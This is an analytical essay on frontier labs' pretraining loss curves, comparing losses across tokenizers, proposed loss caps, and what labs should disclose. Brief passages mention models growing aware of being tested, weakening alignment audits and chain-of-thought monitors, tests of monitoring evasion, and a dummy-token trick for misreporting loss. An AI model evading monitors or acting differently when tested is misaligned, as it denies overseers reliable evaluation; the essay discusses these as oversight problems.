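The efficiency gain from a new method can also depend on the size of the training run. Tom Davidson of Forethought illustrates this with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

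In that example the multiplier grows by a factor of about 1.3 with every tenfold increase in compute. Ten times the operations then give about 13 times the effective compute, so effective compute grows as C^1.11, where C now means the actual number of operations. Substituting this into the scaling law gives

L − E ∝ C^(−1.11α)

If a company adopts the method, its loss will fall more steeply as actual compute grows, with an exponent of 0.167 instead of 0.15. Even an outsider who knew every model's compute could not tell from the losses whether the exponent had changed or the methods had kept improving.

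This also affects the split between data and recipes. If many recipe improvements work like Davidson's example, an experiment at 10^19 FLOP misses most of their value, and the 3.7-fold figure is too low for frontier models. But some data improvements may also depend on scale, so it isn't clear which way the ratio would move.

How much this distorts estimates of progress depends on when a company makes the comparison. If it tests mixture of experts when its largest runs use 10^20 FLOP, it records a 1.1x gain and attributes later gains to larger runs. If it waits to compare the new design with the old one until its runs reach 10^25 FLOP, it records a 4x gain. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep the distortion small, and asks them to publish the data needed to check.

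### AI-driven acceleration

Some people read the bend as a sign that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR found that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training compute, which provides some support for this reading. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the finding counts against the view that more research labor barely helps unless compute growth accelerates too.

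The bend at OpenAI is much larger, and AI would have had to do a lot more to cause it. Cotra's calculation for Anthropic assumed that training compute and better methods had each supplied half of the earlier growth in effective compute. On the same assumption, if total growth is 7.1 times as fast and training compute is growing no faster than before, methods must be improving about 13 times as fast:

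(7.1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 13.2

Cotra's rule is that research labor has to rise by the square of this figure, so AI would have multiplied OpenAI's research labor by about 174. METR's range of four to ten for the speed-up gives a multiple of 49 to 361. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic was about 10.

Those numbers are hard to believe, even for late 2026. Davidson finds it plausible that limited compute for experiments caps any speed-up at several times today's pace, and a thirteenfold acceleration in methods would probably exceed that cap. AI may well have contributed to the bend, but something else almost certainly did too. Outsiders know less about OpenAI here than about Anthropic, because no assessor has published a finding on whether OpenAI's training compute began to grow faster.

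The timing also fits this explanation poorly. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have each had one roughly twofold speed-up on the ECI. OpenAI's came in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's came in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the first, so nostalgebraist asks why the second isn't the same switch to large-scale RL, made a year later. That argument concerns capabilities, and large-scale RL would not lower a base model's loss. Still, it illustrates how a change within one company can look like a turning point for the whole field.

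### Two stalled years and a recovery

gw prefers a more ordinary explanation and calls it the "null hypothesis to beat". OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, which gw considers common knowledge. Then, in about March 2026, came a model with the codename Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The date fits the bend in METR's chart.

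In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its researchers' accumulated improvements, and then used its spare computing capacity for several larger runs in quick succession. gw infers from the labels on OpenAI's chart that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so more than one could fit in that time if they overlapped. gw does not claim this definitely happened but thinks METR should have included it among its explanations.

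A rough calculation shows that the account could work. Suppose methods improved 1.9-fold a year during the two stalled years, as in Patel and Han's experiments, and OpenAI's computing capacity tripled each year. When the company finally used both, its effective compute would have risen by a factor of about 32:

1.9² × 3² ≈ 32

With a starting loss of 0.90 and a floor of 0.5, that lowers the loss to 0.74 if α is 0.15, and to 0.84 if α is 0.05. OpenAI reached 0.76. Two years of ordinary progress applied all at once would be enough to reach that loss if α is around 0.12 or higher, but not if it is near 0.05. This explanation would be more plausible if the methods work better at larger scale, because improvements found during the stall would have had a larger effect when OpenAI returned to larger runs.

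METR's comparison with Anthropic also fits this explanation. A company that kept lowering its loss before 2026 had less to catch up on, so its curve should bend less.

### A measurement artifact

Ord's more basic worry, according to Mowshowitz, is that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of how the company measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small.

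A small test set is probably not enough to explain the bend. All the models are tested on the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises every model's loss, and much of the error cancels in a comparison between two models. Suppose, for illustration, that the difference between two models' losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 across tokens. With 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.005. That is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and o3, but far smaller than the fall of about 0.12 that METR's later slope implies between February and November. Chance could easily produce a fall of 0.12 only if the test had fewer than 100 independent tokens. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so such a test would contain more tokens in total, but OpenAI's test set is still unlikely to be that small.

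A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could cause a larger error. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, while GPT-4o used the newer o200k, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the difference. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually fits more text into each token. Each token is then harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text as a whole equally well.

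If o200k needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code (also an invented figure), GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.859 on the older scale. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be 0.05 instead of 0.006. The hidden progress, spread over the nearly three years between GPT-4 and the break, would add about 0.015 a year to the earlier slope and reduce METR's ratio from about seven to about four. Loss would still fall steeply across the later models, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again in 2026.

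Ord also objected that OpenAI's test consists of code, which recent models see more of in training. Ivanov checked this by measuring open-weight models' loss on web pages, on code and on a mixture of other text. The three measurements correlated strongly, and the choice hardly affected the estimate of how fast models improve at a fixed loss. This is reassuring, but the 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026, and Ivanov did not look for a bend. A company could still have produced a bend by sharply increasing the share of code in its training data in 2026.

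The age of the test text matters in a similar way. Ivanov used only text written after every model's training data ended, so that no model had an advantage. If some of OpenAI's test code dates from 2025, models with more recent training data may know the software libraries it uses, but GPT-4 could not.

Capability indices also seem to suggest that the break in OpenAI's loss is an artifact. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a break at the same time. METR would have expected one, because a base model's loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence. In a note of December 5, three METR researchers offered another explanation. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as long written reasoning, and improving this can raise benchmark scores while hardly changing the loss. OpenAI's models have relied to varying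 degrees on this and on lower loss over the years, so capabilities could have risen steadily while the loss first stayed flat and then dropped. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. If they are right, the missing break in capabilities is only weak evidence that OpenAI measured the loss badly.

### Telling the explanations apart

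The explanations overlap, and all of them may be partly true. OpenAI could have recovered from a stall with some help from AI, on a test that exaggerates the change. But they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What OpenAI's loss should do next | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is speeding up research | Keep falling as fast or faster, even if training compute grows at its earlier rate | Training compute for each base model, and how much each new method saves |
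| OpenAI is recovering from a stall | Slow down once the company has used its accumulated research and spare capacity | Training compute for each base model, with little growth before 2026 and a jump in March |
| The measurement is misleading | Show a smaller bend on other text, or per byte instead of per token | The same 13 models' losses on a larger and more varied test |

The measurement is the easiest to check, because OpenAI could test the same models again without revealing anything about their training. Compute figures of the kind Raschka asked for would be more useful for distinguishing between the other two. If training compute jumped 30-fold in early 2026, there would be little left to attribute to AI. If it grew threefold a year throughout, gw's account would have to rest on accumulated research alone, and two years of research at Patel and Han's rate would yield less than a fourfold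 gain.

Without such figures, forecasters have to wait for more models, but the two explanations that accept the measurements soon lead to different predictions. At METR's later slope of 0.156 a year, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. The average decline from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, including the stall and recovery, was about 0.043 a year, and at that rate the same drop would take about 17 months. Reaching 0.70 early would not prove that AI was responsible, since OpenAI may still have spare capacity to use. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

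## Whether loss can be compared across laboratories and turned into capability

A loss of 0.70 has a definite meaning only on OpenAI's own test. Anthropic could report the same number for a much weaker or much stronger model, because the two companies split text into tokens differently and test on different code. An overseer who wants to set one loss limit for every company first has to put the losses on a common scale. A forecaster also needs to know what a model with a given loss can do, which has changed a lot as companies have put more effort into reinforcement learning.

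### Tokens and bytes

Differences between tokenizers are the easiest to correct. Suppose laboratories A and B test their models on the same text. A's tokens average 4 bytes (a byte is roughly one character of English or code), and its model has a loss of 1.0 per token. B's tokens average 3 bytes, and its model has a loss of 0.75. B's model looks better, but each of its tokens covers less text and so leaves less to guess. Dividing each loss by the bytes per token, and by ln 2 to get bits, gives:

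1.0 / (4 × 0.693) = 0.361 bits per byte

0.75 / (3 × 0.693) = 0.361 bits per byte

The two models predict the text equally well.

The LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026) used this point to argue against a shared limit in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, posted the day OpenAI published its curve. Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers its loss per token and makes its models look closer to any fixed limit than they are. With the invented averages above, a limit of 0.70 per token would stop laboratory B at a model whose loss would be 0.93 on A's scale. If A's scale were OpenAI's, that model would be slightly worse than GPT-4.

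Three OpenAI employees quickly replied that the company had not yet made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. The arithmetic is easy, as they said, because any laboratory can count the bytes in its own test text. Davidmanheim still objected that people who propose a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair.

The tokenizer doesn't affect the scaling exponent. On a fixed text, converting from one token length to another multiplies every loss by the same number, so E and A change by that factor and α stays the same. The conversion does change the slope of a loss curve. A fall of 0.156 a year at 4 bytes per token would be 0.117 a year at 3 bytes. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Comparing shapes is safer than comparing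 slopes. Readers can compare the factor by which each company's decline sped up, because the tokenizer cancels out of that ratio.

### Test text and training data

Outsiders can't correct for differences in the test text. The loss is an average over the whole text, and codebases contain varying amounts of routine material, such as license notices and automatically generated files, which any good model predicts almost perfectly. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0 on handwritten code and nearly zero on routine material. Its loss would be about 0.90 on a codebase with 10% routine material and 0.70 on one with 30%. On OpenAI's scale, that difference of 0.20 is about the gap between GPT-4 and a model that Pachocki expects to be transformative.

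oaoage reports Kaplan's warning that choices about training and the format of the evaluation can also shift the loss. For example, a model that sees a whole file before it predicts a line will usually have a lower loss than one that sees only the preceding paragraph. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman mentioned outside checks.

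Contamination, the presence of test text in the training data, lowers the loss without making a model more capable. OpenAI kept its test code out of training, but programmers copy code, so near-identical passages can still get into the training data. If a model had memorized 5% of the test text and predicted it perfectly, a loss of 0.91 would fall to about 0.86, a drop of more than half the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

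The mix of training data also matters, because a company that trains on more code gets a lower loss on code without necessarily improving its models elsewhere. This made little difference in the broad test mixtures that Ivanov used. But the losses of open-weight models sometimes correlated less strongly on individual datasets, and a company's own codebase is more like an individual dataset than a broad mixture.

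### The case for common limits

Pachocki thinks surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through progress on compression. If so, loss could be a shared benchmark of general intelligence, regardless of how much of the development work AI does. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki extrapolated from recent progress to get his loss window of about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what new capabilities will appear there and says developers may not be testing for them today.

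Pachocki also expects the main methods of auditing a model's alignment to keep getting worse, and models to become more aware of when someone is testing them. For example, he says developers might have to develop a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of bad behavior in the reasoning a model writes down, before they cross a first limit. Further limits would follow. He has not said that the first limit should be 0.70, and he would base the limits on "perplexity and other measurements".

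The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 has little evidence behind it. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Developers learned what a model with a loss of 0.76 could do by building one. That experience makes it reasonable to expect new capabilities at 0.70, but an overseer can't tell from it which ones to prepare for.

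A lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident new model has a lower loss only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose one model always gives the right token a probability of 0.6, so its top choice is always right and its loss is 0.51. Another model gives the right token 0.99 nine times out of ten and 0.01 the tenth time. Its top choice is wrong for one token in ten, but its loss is only 0.47. Large language models rarely differ in such an artificial way, and Raschka is fascinated by how well loss still correlates with perceived real-world performance.

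### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the data but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. It does not reflect gains from RL, companies can shift the number, and a cap on it could push them toward heavier RL. For the first, he set OpenAI's published losses beside scores on the AECI. These are the figures that oaoage and Faisal report:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
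| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. To keep dangerous abilities out of reach, an overseer needs to know the upper limit of what a model can do.

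The table also gives a rough estimate of how much the RL contributed. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, and neither is a reasoning model. At that rate, gaining the 22 points that separate GPT-4o from o3 would have required lowering the loss by about 0.06, the full distance from 0.76 to 0.70. The rate comes from a single pair of models and could easily be different at lower losses.

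The choice of index probably does not explain the gap. According to the notes page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because Anthropic added many benchmarks of its own, but the two indices nearly agree on the reasoning models o1 and o3. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5 for o3.

Kaplan warns that scaling up RL to get around a cap "may be a more dangerous path". Faisal explains that companies might build smaller pretrained models and then put them through heavier optimization that could be less safe. Lorica mentions RL's own alignment problems, and adds that companies could use the time under a cap to find better ways to train. No company has trained under such a cap, so the warning is a prediction about incentives. It is plausible because o3 showed how much RL can add to a model whose loss has barely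 changed.

Zach Stein-Perlman similarly argued, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, that algorithms would keep improving under any cap on finished models, and that a rival that stole them could suddenly end the slowdown. Stein-Perlman would rather cap compute or require a delay before companies deploy new models. Davidmanheim agreed that a limit on pretraining alone is "fundamentally insufficient". Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score taken after RL, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

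### How a laboratory could raise its loss

Stein-Perlman also thought it would surely be easy to raise a model's loss while hardly harming the capabilities a company cares about. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing that letter, but it could be arbitrarily capable otherwise.

A less conspicuous method would be to add a dummy token that never occurs in real text and have the model give it a probability of 6% at every position. The probability of each real token would then be 94% of what it was, and the loss would rise by

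−ln(0.94) ≈ 0.062

The company would report a loss of 0.76 for a model with a loss of 0.70. The model would still rank the real tokens in the same order, and the company could remove the dummy token before using the model.

Davidmanheim thinks a base model's loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, except by deliberate sabotage of this kind. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's post suggests that regulatory scrutiny might deter gaming. An assessor who could inspect the model would quickly find a dummy token, but would find it much harder to object if a company had trained on a little less code of the kind in the test, since the company could have had ordinary reasons for doing so.

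### How fast capability rises at a fixed loss

Ivanov's study of open-weight models is the best public measurement of how much progress a cap on loss would leave untouched. The 19 models have 8 billion to a trillion parameters. They were all the reasoning models that had an ECI score and an available base model, apart from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on Ivanov's machine. Ivanov adjusted each base model's loss for the tokenizer and fitted

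ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant c is the yearly rise in scores among models with equal loss, estimated at 6.9 points with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov then used Epoch AI's method to estimate that the best open-weight models had improved by 13.3 points a year since reasoning models appeared. The rise at equal loss is 52% of that rate, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

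If that carried over to the leading laboratories, a cap on loss would leave about half the present pace of progress, with an interval of 35% to 75%. It could leave more than half, because companies that could no longer lower their loss would put more work into everything else. Ivanov notes that slowing progress to half speed would still be better than doing nothing, and might be the right amount.

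Small changes to the method hardly changed the result. Larger ones, such as using only one laboratory's models, sometimes had more effect, but 52% always stayed within the error bars, which are wide because there are only 19 models. Newer models also tend to have lower losses, which makes the effects of release date and loss hard to separate.

Benchmark optimization could make the 52% too high. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize more aggressively for benchmarks, which raises scores without lowering the loss. If growing benchmark optimization added 2 points a year to both of Ivanov's trends, the share without it would be 4.9/11.3, or 43%.

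The sample may also understate how much capability can improve at a fixed loss, because Ivanov included only reasoning models. The 6.9 points a year therefore exclude the jump that came when companies first trained models to reason. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, more than three times that rate. Another new training method could produce a similar jump, and no one could predict it from the loss.

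### Predicting scores without laboratory data

Forecasters can bypass loss and relate public benchmark scores directly to compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, using about 100 public models and training none of their own. They found that a few underlying factors explained most of the variation across benchmarks. Within a family of models, these factors rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, though families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests, a method that requires no compute figures but can only be used once a model is finished and can be tested.

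Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models and more than 2,000 new ones. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve, called the capability boundary, that should lie above 98% of the models at any level of compute. Using a high percentile instead of the average discounts models that were trained badly after pretraining, and using 98% instead of the maximum keeps a few outliers from setting the curve.

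| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Less so in the earliest test |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult competition mathematics | 54% | No, it kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning over long stories | 54% | Yes |
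| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |

To test the boundaries on later models, the team divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025. It fitted a boundary curve to the models in each of the first three periods and checked it against those in the next. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, more than the intended 2% of later models exceeded the boundary, especially in the earliest test.

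The share, measured separately at each level of compute, missed its target by an average of 2.2 points across the six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 points for a boundary that ignored compute. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a useless boundary at a score of 100%, which no model can exceed, would miss by only 2 points. The team also reports a more informative measure, which penalizes boundaries for lying too far from the scores. By that measure, the S-curve's error was about 21% lower than that of the boundary that ignored compute. Compute therefore moderately improves predictions of the best attainable scores.

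The tests were also easy, because most of the later periods lasted only three months and the team checked the curves only within the range of compute that earlier models had covered. The results therefore support predictions about next quarter's models within that range, but provide little evidence about a model with ten times the compute of any before it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues note that a new kind of training could also raise the boundary at the same compute. For closed models, an outsider would also have to estimate compute, and basing those estimates on benchmark scores would make the forecast circular.

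### Forecasting with a perfectly known exponent

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster knows that a laboratory's exponent is exactly 0.15, its irreducible loss is exactly 0.50, and its effective compute will grow fivefold a year. If the laboratory's latest model has a loss of 0.76, the forecaster can calculate that the loss will be about 0.70 in one year and 0.66 in two.

The forecaster still can't infer from loss what those models will be able to do. If Ivanov's rate applied, a model with a loss of 0.66 built in two years would score about 14 points higher than one with the same loss built today (9.6 to 18 points, using the ends of the interval). That is about a year of progress at the open-weight frontier, so a forecaster who assumed a fixed relationship between loss and score would predict that models will take two years to reach a score they would reach in about one year.

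The pretraining exponent is more useful for predicting some abilities than others. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that base models already scored close to the boundary on tests of knowledge such as MMLU-Pro, so later training added little, but scored far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. A forecaster who knows exactly how pretraining will improve can therefore predict a future model's knowledge better than its reasoning. Reasoning also depends on how much the company spends on RL and how well its methods work, which the exponent doesn't cover.

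An overseer who set a limit on loss would have to keep revising it. At the conversion rate implied by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, Ivanov's 6.9 points a year correspond to about 0.02 of loss. A model with a loss of 0.72 next year would then be about as capable as one with 0.70 today, so the overseer would have to raise the limit by 0.02 to restrict the same abilities. The adjustment could be several times larger in a year when a laboratory finds something like the training that turned GPT-4o's base model into o3.

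## What laboratories would need to disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic have published losses and dates for their base models. A few more numbers per model would let outsiders test most of the explanations that this data leaves open, without learning a company's budget or methods.

Training compute is the most obvious gap in what laboratories disclose. Bachler (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that companies could publish the figures at once because they already have them. Governments need these figures to judge how fast AI could advance, because more compute depends on chip factories and power plants that take years to build, while better methods have no such limits. Ritchie (2026) writes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that researchers lack even a crude compute estimate for almost every leading model of the past year.

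If laboratories disclosed only their compute, many of the errors in outside estimates would remain. The standard below is a synthesis that no company, assessor or legislature has proposed in full. The last column names anyone who has asked for an item or something close to it. "Inferred" means that the item is included only because it would remove some of these errors.

| What to disclose | Error it removes | Who has asked for it |
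|---|---|---|
| Loss in bits per byte, on a test that an outside body holds | Differences in tokenizers and test text, and contamination | Mowshowitz, for comparable losses; the outside test is inferred |
| Pretraining and RL compute, separately, relative to a named model | Mistaking more compute for better methods | Raschka and Bachler, for training compute |
| The date training ended, and the base model used | Release delays, and counting one base model several times | Inferred |
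| A series of small runs with one recipe, and the fitted α and E with their joint uncertainty | Mistaking a change of recipe for scaling | Li and colleagues, for academic papers |
| New recipes rerun at the previous year's compute | Crediting a method with gains that come from a larger run | Davidson |
| The number of models left out, and why | Slopes that depend on which runs a company chose to plot | Li and colleagues, in part |
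| Forecasts recorded before a run and revealed after it | Publishing only the successful predictions | OpenAI, as a plan in 2023 |
| A list of redactions, and whether the conclusions depend on them | Gaps that readers don't notice | METR |

### The test text

Bits per byte corrects for differences between tokenizers, but losses are comparable only if companies measure them on the same text. The test should cover several kinds of text, with a separate loss for each, so that readers can tell a general improvement from the effect of training on more code. Companies would also have to report bits per byte to four decimal places to be about as precise as a loss per token with three. At 4 bytes per token, a difference of 0.001 nats per token is 0.00036 bits per byte.

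An outside body should hold the text, because a public test would soon end up in training data. Running the test is harder, since a company won't share an unreleased base model and the outside body won't want to share its text. An assessor could run the test on the company's machines, but the company might keep a copy of the text.

The outside body would therefore have to replace the text regularly and test some older models on both versions. If an older model gets 0.330 bits per byte on the old text and 0.345 on the new, the new text is harder by 0.015. A newer model's 0.300 on the new text would then correspond to about 0.285 on the old. The correction may differ for a much stronger model, so the body should use several older models and publish how much the correction varies among them.

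### Compute, dates and small runs

Forecasters can fit a scaling exponent using only ratios of compute, but companies need to count compute the same way. The EU's AI Act combines compute from pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning to determine which models are large enough for stricter duties. Forecasters need separate compute figures for pretraining and RL, because only pretraining lowers a base model's loss.

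For example, a company might spend 1 unit of compute on pretraining and 0.01 on RL for one model, then 10 units on each for the next. Total compute rises about 20-fold, but pretraining compute rises only tenfold. If the true exponent is 0.15, a reader who knows only the totals will calculate 0.116 and conclude that halving the reducible loss takes about 400 times the compute instead of 100.

Kevin Lacker, a commenter on Ritchie's article, expects companies to count operations inconsistently and points out that an operation on an old chip isn't worth the same as one on a new chip. A fixed formula, such as six operations per parameter per token for pretraining, would deal with most of the inconsistency. The chip's value matters for costs, but a scaling law depends on the number of operations. Companies should also say when they trained a model on another model's output, because the total doesn't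 include the other model's compute.

Dates matter more when progress is fast. In Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's fit, OpenAI's recent rate is 0.156 a year, so holding back a finished model for three months shifts its point by 0.039, about half the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With two dates and a label, gw and dprkay would not have had to guess the timing of OpenAI's runs or the identity of Anthropic's unnamed models.

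An exponent has to come from runs that differ only in compute, and a company's flagship models rarely do. The checklist that Li and colleagues wrote for academic papers covers most of what a company should report about a series of small runs:

- the formula and its assumptions
- the number of models and the range of their sizes
- the method of counting parameters and operations
- the training data and settings
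- the test data and measure of error
- the fitting procedure, including its starting values and which data it used

A company would want to keep its training data and settings secret. The remaining information reveals much less and is enough for an outsider to repeat the fit.

If the company publishes each run's loss and relative compute, readers can work out which combinations of the exponent α and the floor E fit the data. Separate ranges for α and E aren't enough to do this. In the earlier example of five models, an exponent of 0.109 with a floor of 1.50 fits well, and so does 0.204 with 1.80. Lowering the loss from 2.00 to 1.90 takes about 8 times the compute with the lower pair and about 30 times with the higher pair. A reader given only the two ranges could combine the low exponent with the high floor and get about 580 times, or the high exponent with the low floor and get 3 times,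 though neither combination fits the data.

The company should also give the number of runs it left out, their relative compute and its reasons for omitting them, because the number alone doesn't show whether the slope might be too steep or too shallow.

### New recipes at last year's scale

Davidson describes how companies probably measure the gain from better methods. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3×10^25. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, according to the scaling curve for those methods, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient.

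Some of that gain may exist only because the 2026 run was larger. Davidson therefore wants companies to train with the new methods at the old scale, 10^25 FLOP, and compare the result with the same 2025 curve. If the old methods would have needed 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match that result, the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5. He needs this figure to forecast whether AI systems that automate research could keep speeding it up while a company's stock of chips hardly grows.

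The rerun would take a lot of compute, in this example a third as much as the 2026 model itself. The company could use less by training small models with the new methods, up to perhaps 10^23 FLOP, drawing a curve through their losses and the flagship's, and reading off the loss at 10^25 FLOP. This is much safer than extrapolating because the company has results on both sides of 10^25 FLOP, but the curve could still be wrong if a method's benefit appears suddenly at some scale.

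### Forecasts recorded before training

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss but published the prediction, in a 2023 report, only after it had proved accurate. In that report, the company wrote that it planned to register performance predictions before training large models and hoped others would do the same.

A company can record a forecast without revealing it. Before the training run, it writes the predicted loss, a 90% interval and the planned compute in a file, and publishes a cryptographic hash of that file. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. After the run, the company publishes the file, and anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the forecast hasn't changed.

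The file also needs a long random number. Without one, a rival who knew the rest of the file could try all 301 possible three-decimal losses from 0.600 to 0.900.

A company could still cheat by recording ten forecasts and revealing only the best one. An assessor should therefore keep a numbered register, and the company should have to reveal every forecast by a fixed date, including those for runs it abandoned. Companies might also give intervals so wide that they can't be wrong, so the assessor should score the width of each interval as well as its accuracy.

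A few forecasts would be enough to expose serious overconfidence. A company whose 90% intervals are accurate should miss three or more of five independent forecasts less than 1% of the time. Five hits are weaker evidence of accuracy, because intervals that cover only 70% of outcomes would also produce five hits 17% of the time.

Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can safely be extrapolated. A public register would gradually provide evidence on this for frontier models. To limit what rivals learn, a company could publish only the forecast error, for instance that the loss was 0.5% above the forecast, and let the assessor confirm it.

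### Who needs to see what

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives three reasons for publishing evidence rather than just an assessor's verdict. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from speed, can contribute only if they can see the evidence. Publishing it also lets these scientists judge whether the assessor did a good job.

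The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* for an agreement between the United States and China would have laboratories disclose much more. Cotra (2026) writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that the plan would let everyone see nearly anything an AI researcher can see, including training code and scaling curves. That could work under a treaty that stops rivals from racing, but companies that still compete are unlikely to accept it.

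A more realistic arrangement, also a synthesis, gives each audience what it needs for its own task:

| Item | Public | Assessor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Bits per byte for each released model | Runs the test, including on internal models | Results for internal models without delay |
| Compute | Ratios to a named model | Compute logs | FLOP for each model |
| Dates and base models | For each released model | For every model, from the training records | For internal models as well |
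| Small runs | Losses, relative compute, α and E | The full recipe and every run left out | The assessor's findings |
| New recipes | One overall gain in efficiency per year | The gain from each important change | The overall gain without delay |
| Forecasts | A hash before the run and the forecast after it | The forecast and the reasoning before the run | The forecast before the run |
| Redactions | The kind of information removed, why, and whether conclusions depend on it | The originals | The originals on request |

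METR has already done some of the assessor's work. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages omitted from the public version, and it tried to indicate where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a lighter form of access, an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered about GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model weren't misleading. An assessor could use a similar checklist to ask whether a company left any runs off its loss curve or changed tokenizers partway through.

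Anthropic has started to publish some of the information in the compute row. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and the company wants embedded evaluators to monitor that allocation. This is useful for tracking a company's priorities, but a forecaster fitting a scaling exponent needs to know how much compute each model used.

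### Helping rivals

Companies object mainly that disclosure helps competitors. Relative units answer much of this objection because they hide both the budget and the efficiency of the methods. The named reference model's compute should already be public or no longer sensitive, since one leaked figure would reveal the rest. A common test in bits per byte, by contrast, shows rivals who is ahead.

Delaying publication also helps, since a recipe loses commercial value as competitors find their own improvements. Delay works better for small runs and efficiency gains than for the newest model's loss. At OpenAI's recent rate, with a six-month delay, the public might not learn that a company was approaching a limit of 0.70 until the company had already crossed it.

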